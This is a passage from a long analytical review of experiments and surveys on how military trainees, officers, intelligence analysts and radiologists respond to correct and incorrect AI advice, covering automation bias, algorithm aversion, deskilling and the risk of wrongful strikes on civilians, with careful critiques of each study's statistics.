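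The groups also differ in timing, since the civilians took part in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT became widely known, and the cadets in 2025. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft's tail does not depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair for the practice scores. But the experiments are meant to measure how people respond to AI advice, and three years of using chatbots that are fluent and sometimes wrong could have made people more or less likely to follow it.

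An experiment could separate these causes by assigning training at random. Some cadets would practise aircraft recognition, some would take a course on how AI tools fail, and the rest would get neither. The West Point study compares two existing groups. It supports the claim that these cadets were harder to mislead than these civilians, but it does not show whether any particular course would make an analyst harder to mislead.

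Most of the cadets' advantage came from recognising aircraft better. During practice, before receiving any advice, civilians misidentified 48 of every 100 aircraft and cadets 23, a difference of 25. Wrong AI advice then misled civilians in about 9 of every 100 easier trials and cadets in about 4, a difference of 5. This suggests that improving recognition would matter more in a task like this than improving resistance to wrong advice.

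Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Their case studies include US Army and Navy air defence, where trained crews perform the friend-or-foe task in real operations.

### The Australian decision to shoot

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which trainee officers had to decide whether to shoot, whereas cadets in the aircraft survey only made an identification. In 2024, 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched short films of a possible threat. Each played a gunner 500 metres away who was covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and clicked a mouse to shoot. Their orders allowed fire only after positive identification of hostile intent.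 The briefing added that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not mark someone as an enemy.

In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a soldier. The researchers overlaid some clips with labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial recognition system. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none. Each trainee saw 12 of the 24 clips, for about 20 seconds each. The labels made no difference to the first 54 trainees, who watched clear footage. Another 27 then watched a darker, blurred version.

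The labels made no significant difference there either. With clear footage, trainees decided correctly in 78.6% of clips with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect labels. With blurred footage, they did best when the labels were wrong, at 72.2%, against 69.4% with correct labels and 66.7% with none. (The paper attributes these percentages to the cabin clips alone, but they match its overall results for both series.)

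The experiment found no significant differences, but its sample was too small to rule out a real effect. In the clear round, the gap between correct and incorrect labels was 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. In the blurred round, the margin was about 12 points. The experiment could have missed the effect of a tool that changed one decision in ten. An earlier pilot study by the same team had suggested that labels had some influence.

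What the trainees saw mattered much more. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision at about 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if they held the camera. In blurred footage the figures were 87% and 20%. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers do meet objects they have never seen before. Replacing the gun with an ordinary phone in clear footage lowered correct decisions only from 92% to 86%.

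The camera is the closest thing in these experiments to the well-driller's truck, and a correct label should have helped most with people holding cameras. The statistical models do not test this directly, because they estimate one average effect for labels across armed and unarmed figures. But trainees did not do noticeably better on the cabin clips with correct labels, as they would have if those labels had saved many of the people with cameras.

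### Hesitation or readiness to fire

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that, with clear footage, trainees were correct 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. They suggest that trainees hesitated to pull the trigger, which would be reassuring, but their other results do not fit this interpretation.

Half of the clips showed a weapon, so the two percentages should average out to the overall rate of correct decisions, but they average 82.5% and the overall rate was 77.6%. The camera clips show the inconsistency more clearly. They were half of all the clips in which trainees should have held fire, and trainees got only about 30% of them right. Even with a perfect record on the phone clips, trainees could have been correct in at most about 65% of the cases where they should have held fire.

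The numbers do fit if they describe the decisions that trainees made. On this reading, 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were correct, and so were 68.9% of the decisions to shoot. If the trainees fired in 68% of the clips, the overall rate comes out at 77.6%, as reported:

(0.68 × 68.9%) + (0.32 × 96.1%) = 77.6%

This reverses the conclusion. The trainees shot about 95% of the armed figures, but they also shot about 40% of the unarmed ones. In blurred footage, they still shot about nine in ten armed figures and about half of the unarmed ones. The 68.9% is therefore the share of the people they shot who were armed, and nearly a third were holding a camera or a phone. In signal detection terms, the trainees set a low threshold for shooting. That may be a natural choice for a gunner protecting colleagues, but it is the opposite of hesitation, and it means that unarmed people bear the risk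 when the gunner is unsure.

The trainees mostly did not notice when they were wrong. They remained highly confident in those decisions, and were more confident overall with blurred footage than with clear footage. An analyst that confident would be unlikely to request vetting.

### Why the trainees ignored the labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations. The briefing had warned trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. People also tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information, particularly when the stakes are high. Dobos and colleagues argue that both optimists and pessimists about military AI have assumed that soldiers will pay attention to it.

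Many trainees gave the researchers a simpler reason afterwards, saying that once they had spotted one wrong label, they stopped trusting the rest. Wrong labels were as common as right ones, so the labels carried no information overall, and ignoring them was the correct policy rather than a sign of algorithm aversion. The result shows that trainee officers can disregard a useless tool, but not whether they would use a good one or catch its occasional errors. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments set the AI's accuracy at about 80%.

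Some trainees thought the labels had affected them. In the blurred round, 38% of responses about correct labels described a helpful effect, and 45% of those about incorrect labels described a harmful one. The researchers found that trainees tended to welcome labels that confirmed what they already believed, whether or not the labels were right. This habit would be worrying in an analyst, because a label that repeats the analyst's own mistake most needs checking.

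### How far the results carry over to analysts

None of the three experiments tested working analysts. The cadets and trainees were students in their late teens or twenties, and only 4 of the 81 Australians had combat experience. The Australian researchers recorded who had taken a military ethics course or operated a remote weapon, but left both out of their models of correct decisions. The aircraft surveys compare people who were bad at a newly learned task with people who were fairly good at it. Neither group resembles an interpreter with twenty years' practice, whose skill might make wrong advice easier to spot or might lead to the kind of confidence the Australians showed.

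The tasks also had clear answers. The aircraft survey gave participants the three features that identified an enemy, and it included no civilians. The study's error rates combine friends taken for enemies with enemies taken for friends, so it is unclear whether cadets were better at avoiding false positives in particular. The Australian films came closer to the problem of distinction, because the orders protected the unarmed figures. But one visible object still determined the answer, and no one had to judge a person's status from phone calls or an old photograph.

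The experiments were probably easier than targeting work in two respects. First, the machine was wrong often, and people who see a tool fail every other time stay alert. Staying alert is harder when a tool has been right a hundred times in a row. Second, participants in the aircraft task committed to an answer before seeing the adviser's, whereas an analyst usually sees the AI's label first.

The experiments were also shorter than real work. A session of ten or twelve decisions cannot reproduce the fatigue of a night shift or the pressure of a commander waiting for an answer, and some of the trainees found even 20 seconds per clip too slow to feel urgent. Nor can a session that short detect the loss of skill that the Australian researchers fear will come from years of relying on AI.

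The aircraft surveys also do not cover targets that people miss because the software did not mark them. When participants received no advice, they had no second chance to answer, so the surveys could not show how the lack of advice affected their judgement. Measuring that effect would require participants who had learned to rely on an AI that usually marks the enemy aircraft in a crowded picture but occasionally misses one.

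## Strike-approval experiments and surveys with serving personnel

Approving a strike is a different task from identifying an aircraft. The West Point cadets, who followed wrong AI advice less often than young civilians did, judged pictures that each had a right answer. An officer who reads a strike recommendation sees a claim that somebody is a militant, some of the evidence for it and an estimate of the civilian harm. The officer cannot tell from the screen whether the claim is true, and must also decide whether the target is worth the harm to bystanders. Strike-approval experiments therefore measure how willing people are to act on a recommendation, not how often they are wrong.

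### A replica of a real targeting system

Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa tested this willingness in 2,015 Israeli military personnel. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, they recreated the interface and functions of a decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting, and ran two experiments with it. Some participants assessed intelligence from the AI and others assessed intelligence from human officers.

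The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description that predates the results, describes two opposite possibilities. Participants might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because AI has limits and nobody is clearly accountable for its errors.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers rather than AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

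A reader who commented on the security expert Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports from the paper's tables that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Technological literacy was related to how confident participants were in their decisions.

None of these traits is a skill at identifying targets. In signal detection terms, vengefulness probably lowers a person's threshold for approving a strike without improving their ability to tell militants from civilians. Two officers could read the same folder on the well-driller and disagree because one of them is angrier. Being certain doesn't make someone skilled either, since the Australian trainees who shot people holding cameras were also highly confident.

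### Whether automation bias was absent

The results count against the common fear that officers will approve a machine's recommendation when they would have questioned a colleague's. Shereshevsky is right that legal and ethical writing often assumes this without evidence. But comparing how officers respond to the two sources cannot reveal automation bias without also measuring the machine's accuracy.

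Participants can show algorithm aversion and still rely too much on the AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that only 40 of every 100 recommendations deserve approval, whether they come from human officers or the AI. Participants approve 70 of every 100 from the officers and 60 of every 100 from the AI. Researchers would report algorithm aversion because participants favored the officers, but at least 20 of the 60 AI recommendations they approved were bad, as were at least 30 of the 70 from the officers.

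The finding of aversion has the same weakness. If the AI is less accurate than the intelligence officers, people who approve fewer of its recommendations are showing good judgement. The researchers could call the difference aversion in the strict sense only if they knew how often each source was right.

The larger gap at high collateral damage also has more than one explanation. Shereshevsky points to research suggesting that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. However, the gap could widen even if participants' opinion of the AI stayed the same. In a simple model, an officer approves a strike when

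p × V > C

where p is the officer's estimate of the chance that the target is genuine, V is the value of hitting a genuine target, and C is the cost of the expected harm to bystanders. (The model leaves out the further harm of killing the wrong person.) Say an officer believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. If C is half of V, the officer approves both recommendations. If C rises to 85% of V, the officer approves only the human one, although the officer trusts the AI exactly as much as before.

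By contrast, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, concluded that people trusted a robot adviser too much when they had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation under uncertainty. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or appeared on a screen.

The two results may be compatible. People who cannot tell what a picture shows, like the civilians who guessed at aircraft, have little to rely on except the adviser. But an officer who is unsure about a strike can refuse it, and refusing looks safer when many bystanders would die.

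### What explanations can and cannot fix

*Black Box Warfare* recommends "explainable AI", meaning features that show users some of the reasons for a recommendation. According to its abstract, which Schneier reprints, these features reduce algorithm aversion and promote more thoughtful evaluation. The same reader reports that the second experiment displayed three pieces of source data with each strike scenario.

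If those data appeared only in the second experiment, the effect of explanations depends on a comparison between two experiments, and differences in their participants or timing could have contributed to it. The gap could also have closed because participants approved more of the AI's strikes once they saw the grounds for them, which would put more people at risk. Alternatively, they might have approved fewer strikes from human analysts, which would reduce the number of people at risk.

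More approval is an improvement only if the newly accepted recommendations are right. In the example of the well-driller's yard, a system could display the genuine photograph, call about pipes and phone records. An officer who knew nothing about the district would feel better informed and probably approve the strike. Only someone with local knowledge would be likely to recognise the yard as a well-driller's.

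An explanation therefore probably protects civilians most when its reader is skilled enough at the task to find fault with it. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, published a study that comes closer to testing this because it measured accuracy. Experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations. But the recommendations concerned user interface settings, and choosing those is very different from deciding whether a man is a militant.

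The same study also found that self-rated experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-rated non-experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations when the presentation changed each time. If changing the presentation alone can increase acceptance, a rise in acceptance is weak evidence that users understood the recommendations.

A better experiment on strike approval would include some recommendations with errors that a skilled reader could detect from the source data. Researchers would compare experienced analysts with novices, recording how often each group approved right and wrong recommendations. Good explanations would widen the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong recommendations, while merely persuasive ones would raise both rates.

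### One recommendation and hundreds

Participants in an experiment have time to read the case, but in war there may be little time. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Georgia Tech (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, so it does not measure how long anyone spent on each.

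Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI can reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him in a report on Maven. If he is right about the speed, the human check takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so a commander in a hurry gains more by shortening it.

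Under this pressure, attitudes may not predict behaviour. An officer who distrusts the software may still approve its recommendation in 20 seconds, as press reports from Gaza describe, if two hundred more are waiting. Participants who know researchers are watching may also take more care than they would on a night shift. *Black Box Warfare* provides good evidence about what military personnel prefer when they consider a case, but little about how many cases they would consider properly in a busy week.

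AI can also increase the number of strikes even when officers are more reluctant to approve its targets, because it can generate so many more of them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the targets from the human-led process but only 60% of those from the AI, the number of approved strikes would still rise from 90 to 10,950 a year, about 120 times as many. If the same small share of each list were misidentified civilians, and officers could not pick them out, the number of civilians struck by mistake would rise by the same factor.

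Shereshevsky's own concern here is lawful targets. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on combatants but does not require them, and that armed forces have held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. He describes this as a theoretical argument. Even so, it is a reason to take only limited comfort from a finding of algorithm aversion, because officers can be warier of each recommendation and still approve far more strikes if they receive many more recommendations.

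Nor could the experiment capture the triage trap that Talbert describes, because it only gave participants a recommendation to accept or refuse.

### What US officers want from military AI

Surveys of American officers address the broader question of which features make an AI system seem trustworthy. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. He reports the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Most of the officers were between 36 and 55, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from this group.

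Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions, which differed in nine features, on a scale from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". He converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

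| Feature | Less trusted version | More trusted version |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Most: 0.47 | Fewest: 0.78 |
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared with a person: 0.68 |
| Regulation | None: 0.58 | International: 0.67 |
| Purpose | Strikes: 0.61 | Intelligence collection: 0.68 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium: 0.62 | High: 0.67 |

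(The figures for fewest deaths, no regulation, strikes and medium contribution follow from the effects that Lushenko estimated.)

Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter steps on the original five-point scale. The effect was this large partly because deaths in the scenarios ranged from no more than two to very large numbers, while precision varied only from moderate to maximum. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it. American and international regulation received almost the same rating.

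The ratings mix trust in the software with approval of the strike, which targeting staff need to keep apart. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But a system can identify its target perfectly and still kill many bystanders, so an officer who gives it a low score may be objecting to the strike rather than doubting the software.

Officers gave higher ratings to more precise systems, which is closer to calibrated trust. They could do this because the description stated the precision. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems without a human to hold accountable, but precision and accuracy can differ widely, as they did in the invented district.

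Another officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this is algorithm aversion, because no level of accuracy would change the officer's mind. Surveyed officers were more trusting overall. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an early summary for the Brookings Institution, stressed that officers question the merits of working with AI, but nearly all the average ratings were on the trusting side of the scale's midpoint.

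Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation. Moving from full autonomy to shared control raised trust by 0.09, but none of the nine features described the skill, training or workload of the person sharing control.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about advice to leaders on strategy, but the survey's scenario described a technology that an army uses in battle. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, he described the survey as a test of willingness to work with AI on the battlefield. The survey is therefore more relevant to targeting than the later title suggests. However, it did not require any officer to approve a particular recommendation, and Lushenko acknowledges that a questionnaire cannot reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis.

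### Rank, education and experience

Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks, which he attributes to a strong shared professional culture. The sample may also explain this result, since nearly all the respondents were senior, most had decades of service, and all were students at a war college. A survey of people with such similar careers is unlikely to detect how experience or education affects trust. Lushenko did find weak evidence that officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted it more.

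Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow surveyed cadets, who are less experienced than the senior officers, for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). The paper questions the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. Lushenko's later paper cites it as finding that service members do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely, that they distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI that advises leaders, and that they care whether its use complies with domestic and international law. The senior officers also distrusted full autonomy and valued regulation. Lushenko adds that other researchers found largely similar concerns in a survey of senior British officers.

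The resemblance between cadets and colonels suggests that doubts about autonomous weapons do not depend on long service, but it does not show that they would respond alike to a doubtful target. Any difference between them would also be hard to attribute to experience, because the two groups grew up with different technology. Lushenko cites research suggesting that people born between 1997 and 2007 are sceptical of AI, so a cadet and a colonel could give the same rating for different reasons.

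## Studies of professional analysts and of radiologists

Published experiments on working analysts are rare and small. Three tested twelve Israeli interpreters of radar images, 32 American intelligence analysts and four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force. Only the Israelis had a target-recognition tool, and all twelve were experts, so none of the three can show whether experienced analysts resist a tool's mistakes better than novices do. Several experiments have tested this with radiologists. Like analysts, radiologists search images for rare things that resemble harmless ones, and their colleagues can often establish afterwards what an image showed.

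### Radar analysts with a recognition aid

In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007), expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force searched images from synthetic aperture radar, an airborne radar whose images look little like photographs and are hard to interpret. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors, and the analysts clicked on those they thought were targets. In half of the blocks, red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated recognition system had picked out. The researchers told the analysts what share of the rectangles was correct (the system's precision). Each block with rectangles was matched with a block without them that used mirror images of the same pictures.

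| Tool's precision | Targets marked: unaided | Targets marked: aided | Distractors marked: unaided | Distractors marked: aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% |

When the analysts knew that the tool was good, they marked targets more readily. They found more of the targets, but their false positives also rose by half. When they knew it was poor, they were more cautious about marking targets than they were without it, and they missed more. In signal detection terms, the tool shifted their threshold but did little to improve their ability to tell targets from distractors. In an image with equal numbers of targets and distractors, about 76% of the unaided analysts' marks would have been correct, compared with 72% with the best tool.

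The West Point cadets also adjusted to a description of their adviser, but that description was unrelated to its performance. The Israeli analysts had an accurate figure for the tool's precision, and it still led them to mark more of the wrong objects. Telling analysts how precise a tool is therefore helps calibrate their trust but doesn't guarantee fewer false positives.

The evidence about discrimination is weak because twelve people are too few to detect a modest change. The published d′ scores also conflict with the differences listed beside them, which have the opposite sign at all three levels of precision, so it is unclear whether the analysts became slightly better or worse at the task with the best tool.

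Setter and colleagues suggest that a tool should give a confidence level for each object. Analysts could then apply a looser standard to the marks with the highest confidence and stay strict about the rest, which would find more targets without adding false positives. This would work only if marks with higher scores were more likely to be correct. Analysts would apply the looser standard to the drilling rig that a detector labels "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.87.

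Earlier reviews of automation research estimated that aids start to help people at about 70% reliability. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that this threshold is an average across very different studies and may not apply to searching for vehicles on a battlefield. The Israeli results are roughly consistent with the threshold, since only the 80% reliable tool helped analysts find more targets.

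Experiments on combat identification have mostly used soldiers, also in small numbers. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their sight during live-fire exercises and decided whether to engage friendly or threat targets. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers searched a virtual environment for human figures, using a detector that was more likely to detect one side than the other. A box around a figure could therefore hint at which side the person was on, although the software had not identified anybody. The same could happen with a detector trained mostly on pictures of military vehicles.

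### The Brazilian pilot

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a language model system that answers questions from technical manuals and cites the passages it used. It runs offline because intelligence staff cannot send classified images or doctrine over outside networks. An analyst trying to identify a radar could ask it which antenna shapes to look for. The four Brazilian analysts and the system took the same test separately, and the analysts have not yet worked with it.

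Two of the four analysts had four to seven years' experience and two had more. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions on radio waves and antennas with the manual open. Three got all ten right and the fourth got eight, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The researchers' preferred version of the software got eight right in 7.1 minutes. That equals the lowest analyst's score and is below the analysts' average of 9.5, although Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score.

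The 7.1-minute time is also for a version that gave only the letter of each answer. When the software had to justify its answers, which the researchers consider essential for auditing them, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. A smaller model got seven answers right without justifications and five with them. That difference could be chance on a ten-question test, but it is a reason not to assume that requiring justifications makes a model more accurate.

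Each analyst then wrote a target report by hand from a reconnaissance image. On average, they rated the mental demand of this task 6 out of 7. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of the reports, so the pilot offers no evidence on how many AI errors analysts catch.

Four analysts are also too few to show how reliably such analysts catch the assistant's mistakes. Even if all four had caught a planted mistake, the share of similar analysts who would catch it could still be as low as 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers explain the small sample by saying that very few people in Brazil have the necessary training. In the next phase, the same analysts will write a report with the assistant's help and rate their workload, their trust and the system's ease of use. To learn about errors, the researchers would also have to plant some wrong answers and score the reports.

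### Half an hour of training

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested a different skill, telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Targeting staff also need this skill, because a fabricated picture could lead them to put a building on a target list. The 32 analysts, all US government employees, judged 40 images in 2024, attended a 30-minute lesson on the flaws that image generators leave, and judged 40 more. They had no AI advice.

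The researchers divided the images into two sets. Some analysts saw set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the others saw them in the opposite order. The paper's regression implies these scores:

| Order | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, then set B | 72% | 73% | +1 |
| Set B, then set A | 68% | 78% | +10 |

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, to about 82%. But those 9 points are the difference between the two groups' gains, and such a difference appears whenever one set of images is easier than the other, even if the training had no effect. Averaging the two gains cancels out the difference in difficulty and gives about 5.5 points. The gains that the researchers list for analysts with different amounts of experience also average 5.5.

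The same correction changes the paper's other main conclusion, that the lesson mostly stopped analysts from calling real photographs fake. The researchers reported gains of 14 points on real photographs and 4 on generated images. Averaging the two groups gives gains of about 3 and 8 points instead. The paper's signal detection analysis, which averages across the groups, supports the averaged figures. It shows a clear rise of 0.36 in d′ and a slight, statistically insignificant shift towards calling images generated. The lesson therefore probably improved the analysts' judgement, but afterwards they still mistook about a third of the real photographs for fakes.

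Intelligence analysts showed no advantage in this task over members of the public, who had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the images came. Experience in digital forensics seemed to help. Before the lesson, analysts with no such experience scored 63%, while those with less than a year and those with more both scored about 74%. After the lesson, scores rose by 9 points for analysts with no experience, 5 for those with less than a year and 2 for those with more.

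Each group had only about ten people, so these differences are uncertain, but half an hour of teaching may have raised the beginners almost to their experienced colleagues' starting level. The second test immediately followed the lesson, so whether the improvement lasts is unknown.

### Radiologists who get wrong advice

The clearest comparison of experts and novices comes from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

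| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right, but they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger, an error comparable to labelling a civilian truck a launcher.

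Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. If a tool were wrong one time in 20 and the radiologists behaved as they did here, the novices would be correct 77% of the time and the experts 80%. An employer who saw only those totals might conclude that experience was not worth paying for, although the experts led the novices by 26 points in the cases where the tool was wrong.

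The experiment may overstate the harm that wrong advice does. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so they might have made some of their mistakes on the 12 misleading cases without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the suggestions came from a simulated system and the figures do not carry over directly to practice.

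*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in Munich. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software raised a false alarm, usually over a harmless loop or widening in a blood vessel.

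Without the software, the inexperienced readers dismissed 19 of 30 such spots as certainly normal. With it, they dismissed 7 and recommended 21 follow-up scans for these spots instead of 9. The very experienced readers dismissed 19 of 30 both times, and their follow-up recommendations hardly changed.

The Munich experts' complete resistance looks better than the results in mammography, but there were only three of them. All were board-certified neuroradiologists who also treated the brain's blood vessels, and they had probably seen many vessels that looked like aneurysms but were harmless. Such experience builds skill at a narrow task, as looking at hundreds of drilling rigs does for an interpreter, and general seniority may not provide that skill.

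The software also helped the novices find aneurysms. They found 69% alone and all of them with the software, on scans that Kim and colleagues had chosen because the software had marked something. However, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though the sample was small enough that this drop could be due to chance. If an armed force gave novices a similar tool, it might notice that they were finding many more launchers before it noticed that they were also approving more civilian trucks as targets.

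An AI that wrongly indicates that nothing is there can do as much harm as one that raises a false alarm. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists in one experiment detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and more briefly in those cases. Even a skilled analyst could similarly miss a launcher in an orchard if the AI failed to flag it.

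### Who gains from AI advice

A study had 140 radiologists assess chest X-rays for 15 conditions with and without predictions from a real AI. The radiologists' years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and accuracy without AI did not predict whose accuracy would improve with it.

For that last result, the researchers measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy on one group of patients and the improvement on another. If they had used the same patients for both, weak radiologists would have seemed to benefit most, because someone who does badly by chance tends to do better next time, with or without help.

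These findings are compatible with the mammography results. Experts have less to gain from good advice and less to lose from bad advice, and the two effects can cancel out when researchers measure only the average change. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it. For someone choosing staff to check targets, each person's accuracy with AI matters more than how much AI improves it.

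The AI's small errors did little harm, but when it overestimated the chance of disease by more than 80 points on a 100-point scale, the radiologists' own estimates got worse by about 17 points. Overestimates generally did more harm than underestimates of the same size. If analysts respond the same way, a confident false positive is the error they are least likely to correct.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

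Analysts need skills that do not depend on an AI tool to catch its mistakes, and regular use of AI might weaken those skills. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (HMP Global Learning Network). All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected such experienced doctors to be less affected.

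However, the clinics did not switch AI on and off at random. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics introduced AI, so a heavier workload may explain the fall. The researchers also found a steeper fall at clinics with higher starting rates. Chance alone tends to produce that pattern, because an unusually good period is often followed by a more ordinary one.

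A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
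| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other procedures, and that the effect may fade once they stop using it. This would offer little reassurance to a targeting cell, where analysts use the software every day and may have to work without it when a network fails.

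The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill, either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The number of past procedures was a poor measure of skill. The inexperienced doctors found polyps more often than their more experienced colleagues in every phase, possibly because they looked more carefully or because they overestimated the size of what they saw.

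### From the hospital to the targeting cell

Radiologists and targeting analysts both search for things that are rare. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, for example. Both also work under pressure to act on what the software flags. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI alarm they doubted, because of the legal risk if the alarm proved right. In a hospital, following up usually means another scan. The equivalent in targeting would be to send the case for vetting, but an officer who fears blame for letting a launcher escape might approve the strike.

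Experience probably teaches radiologists more than it teaches targeting analysts, because radiologists more often find out when they were wrong. A biopsy or a later scan can show that a suspicious spot was harmless, whereas a strike tends to destroy the evidence. If a strike kills a well-driller whose truck was labeled a launcher, the analyst who approved the label may go on believing it was correct and feel surer about the next similar truck. After twenty years without correction, an analyst could be very confident but no more accurate. The resistance that experienced radiologists showed therefore probably overestimates that of analysts with equally long careers, unless someone investigates past strikes and tells the analysts which identifications were mistaken.

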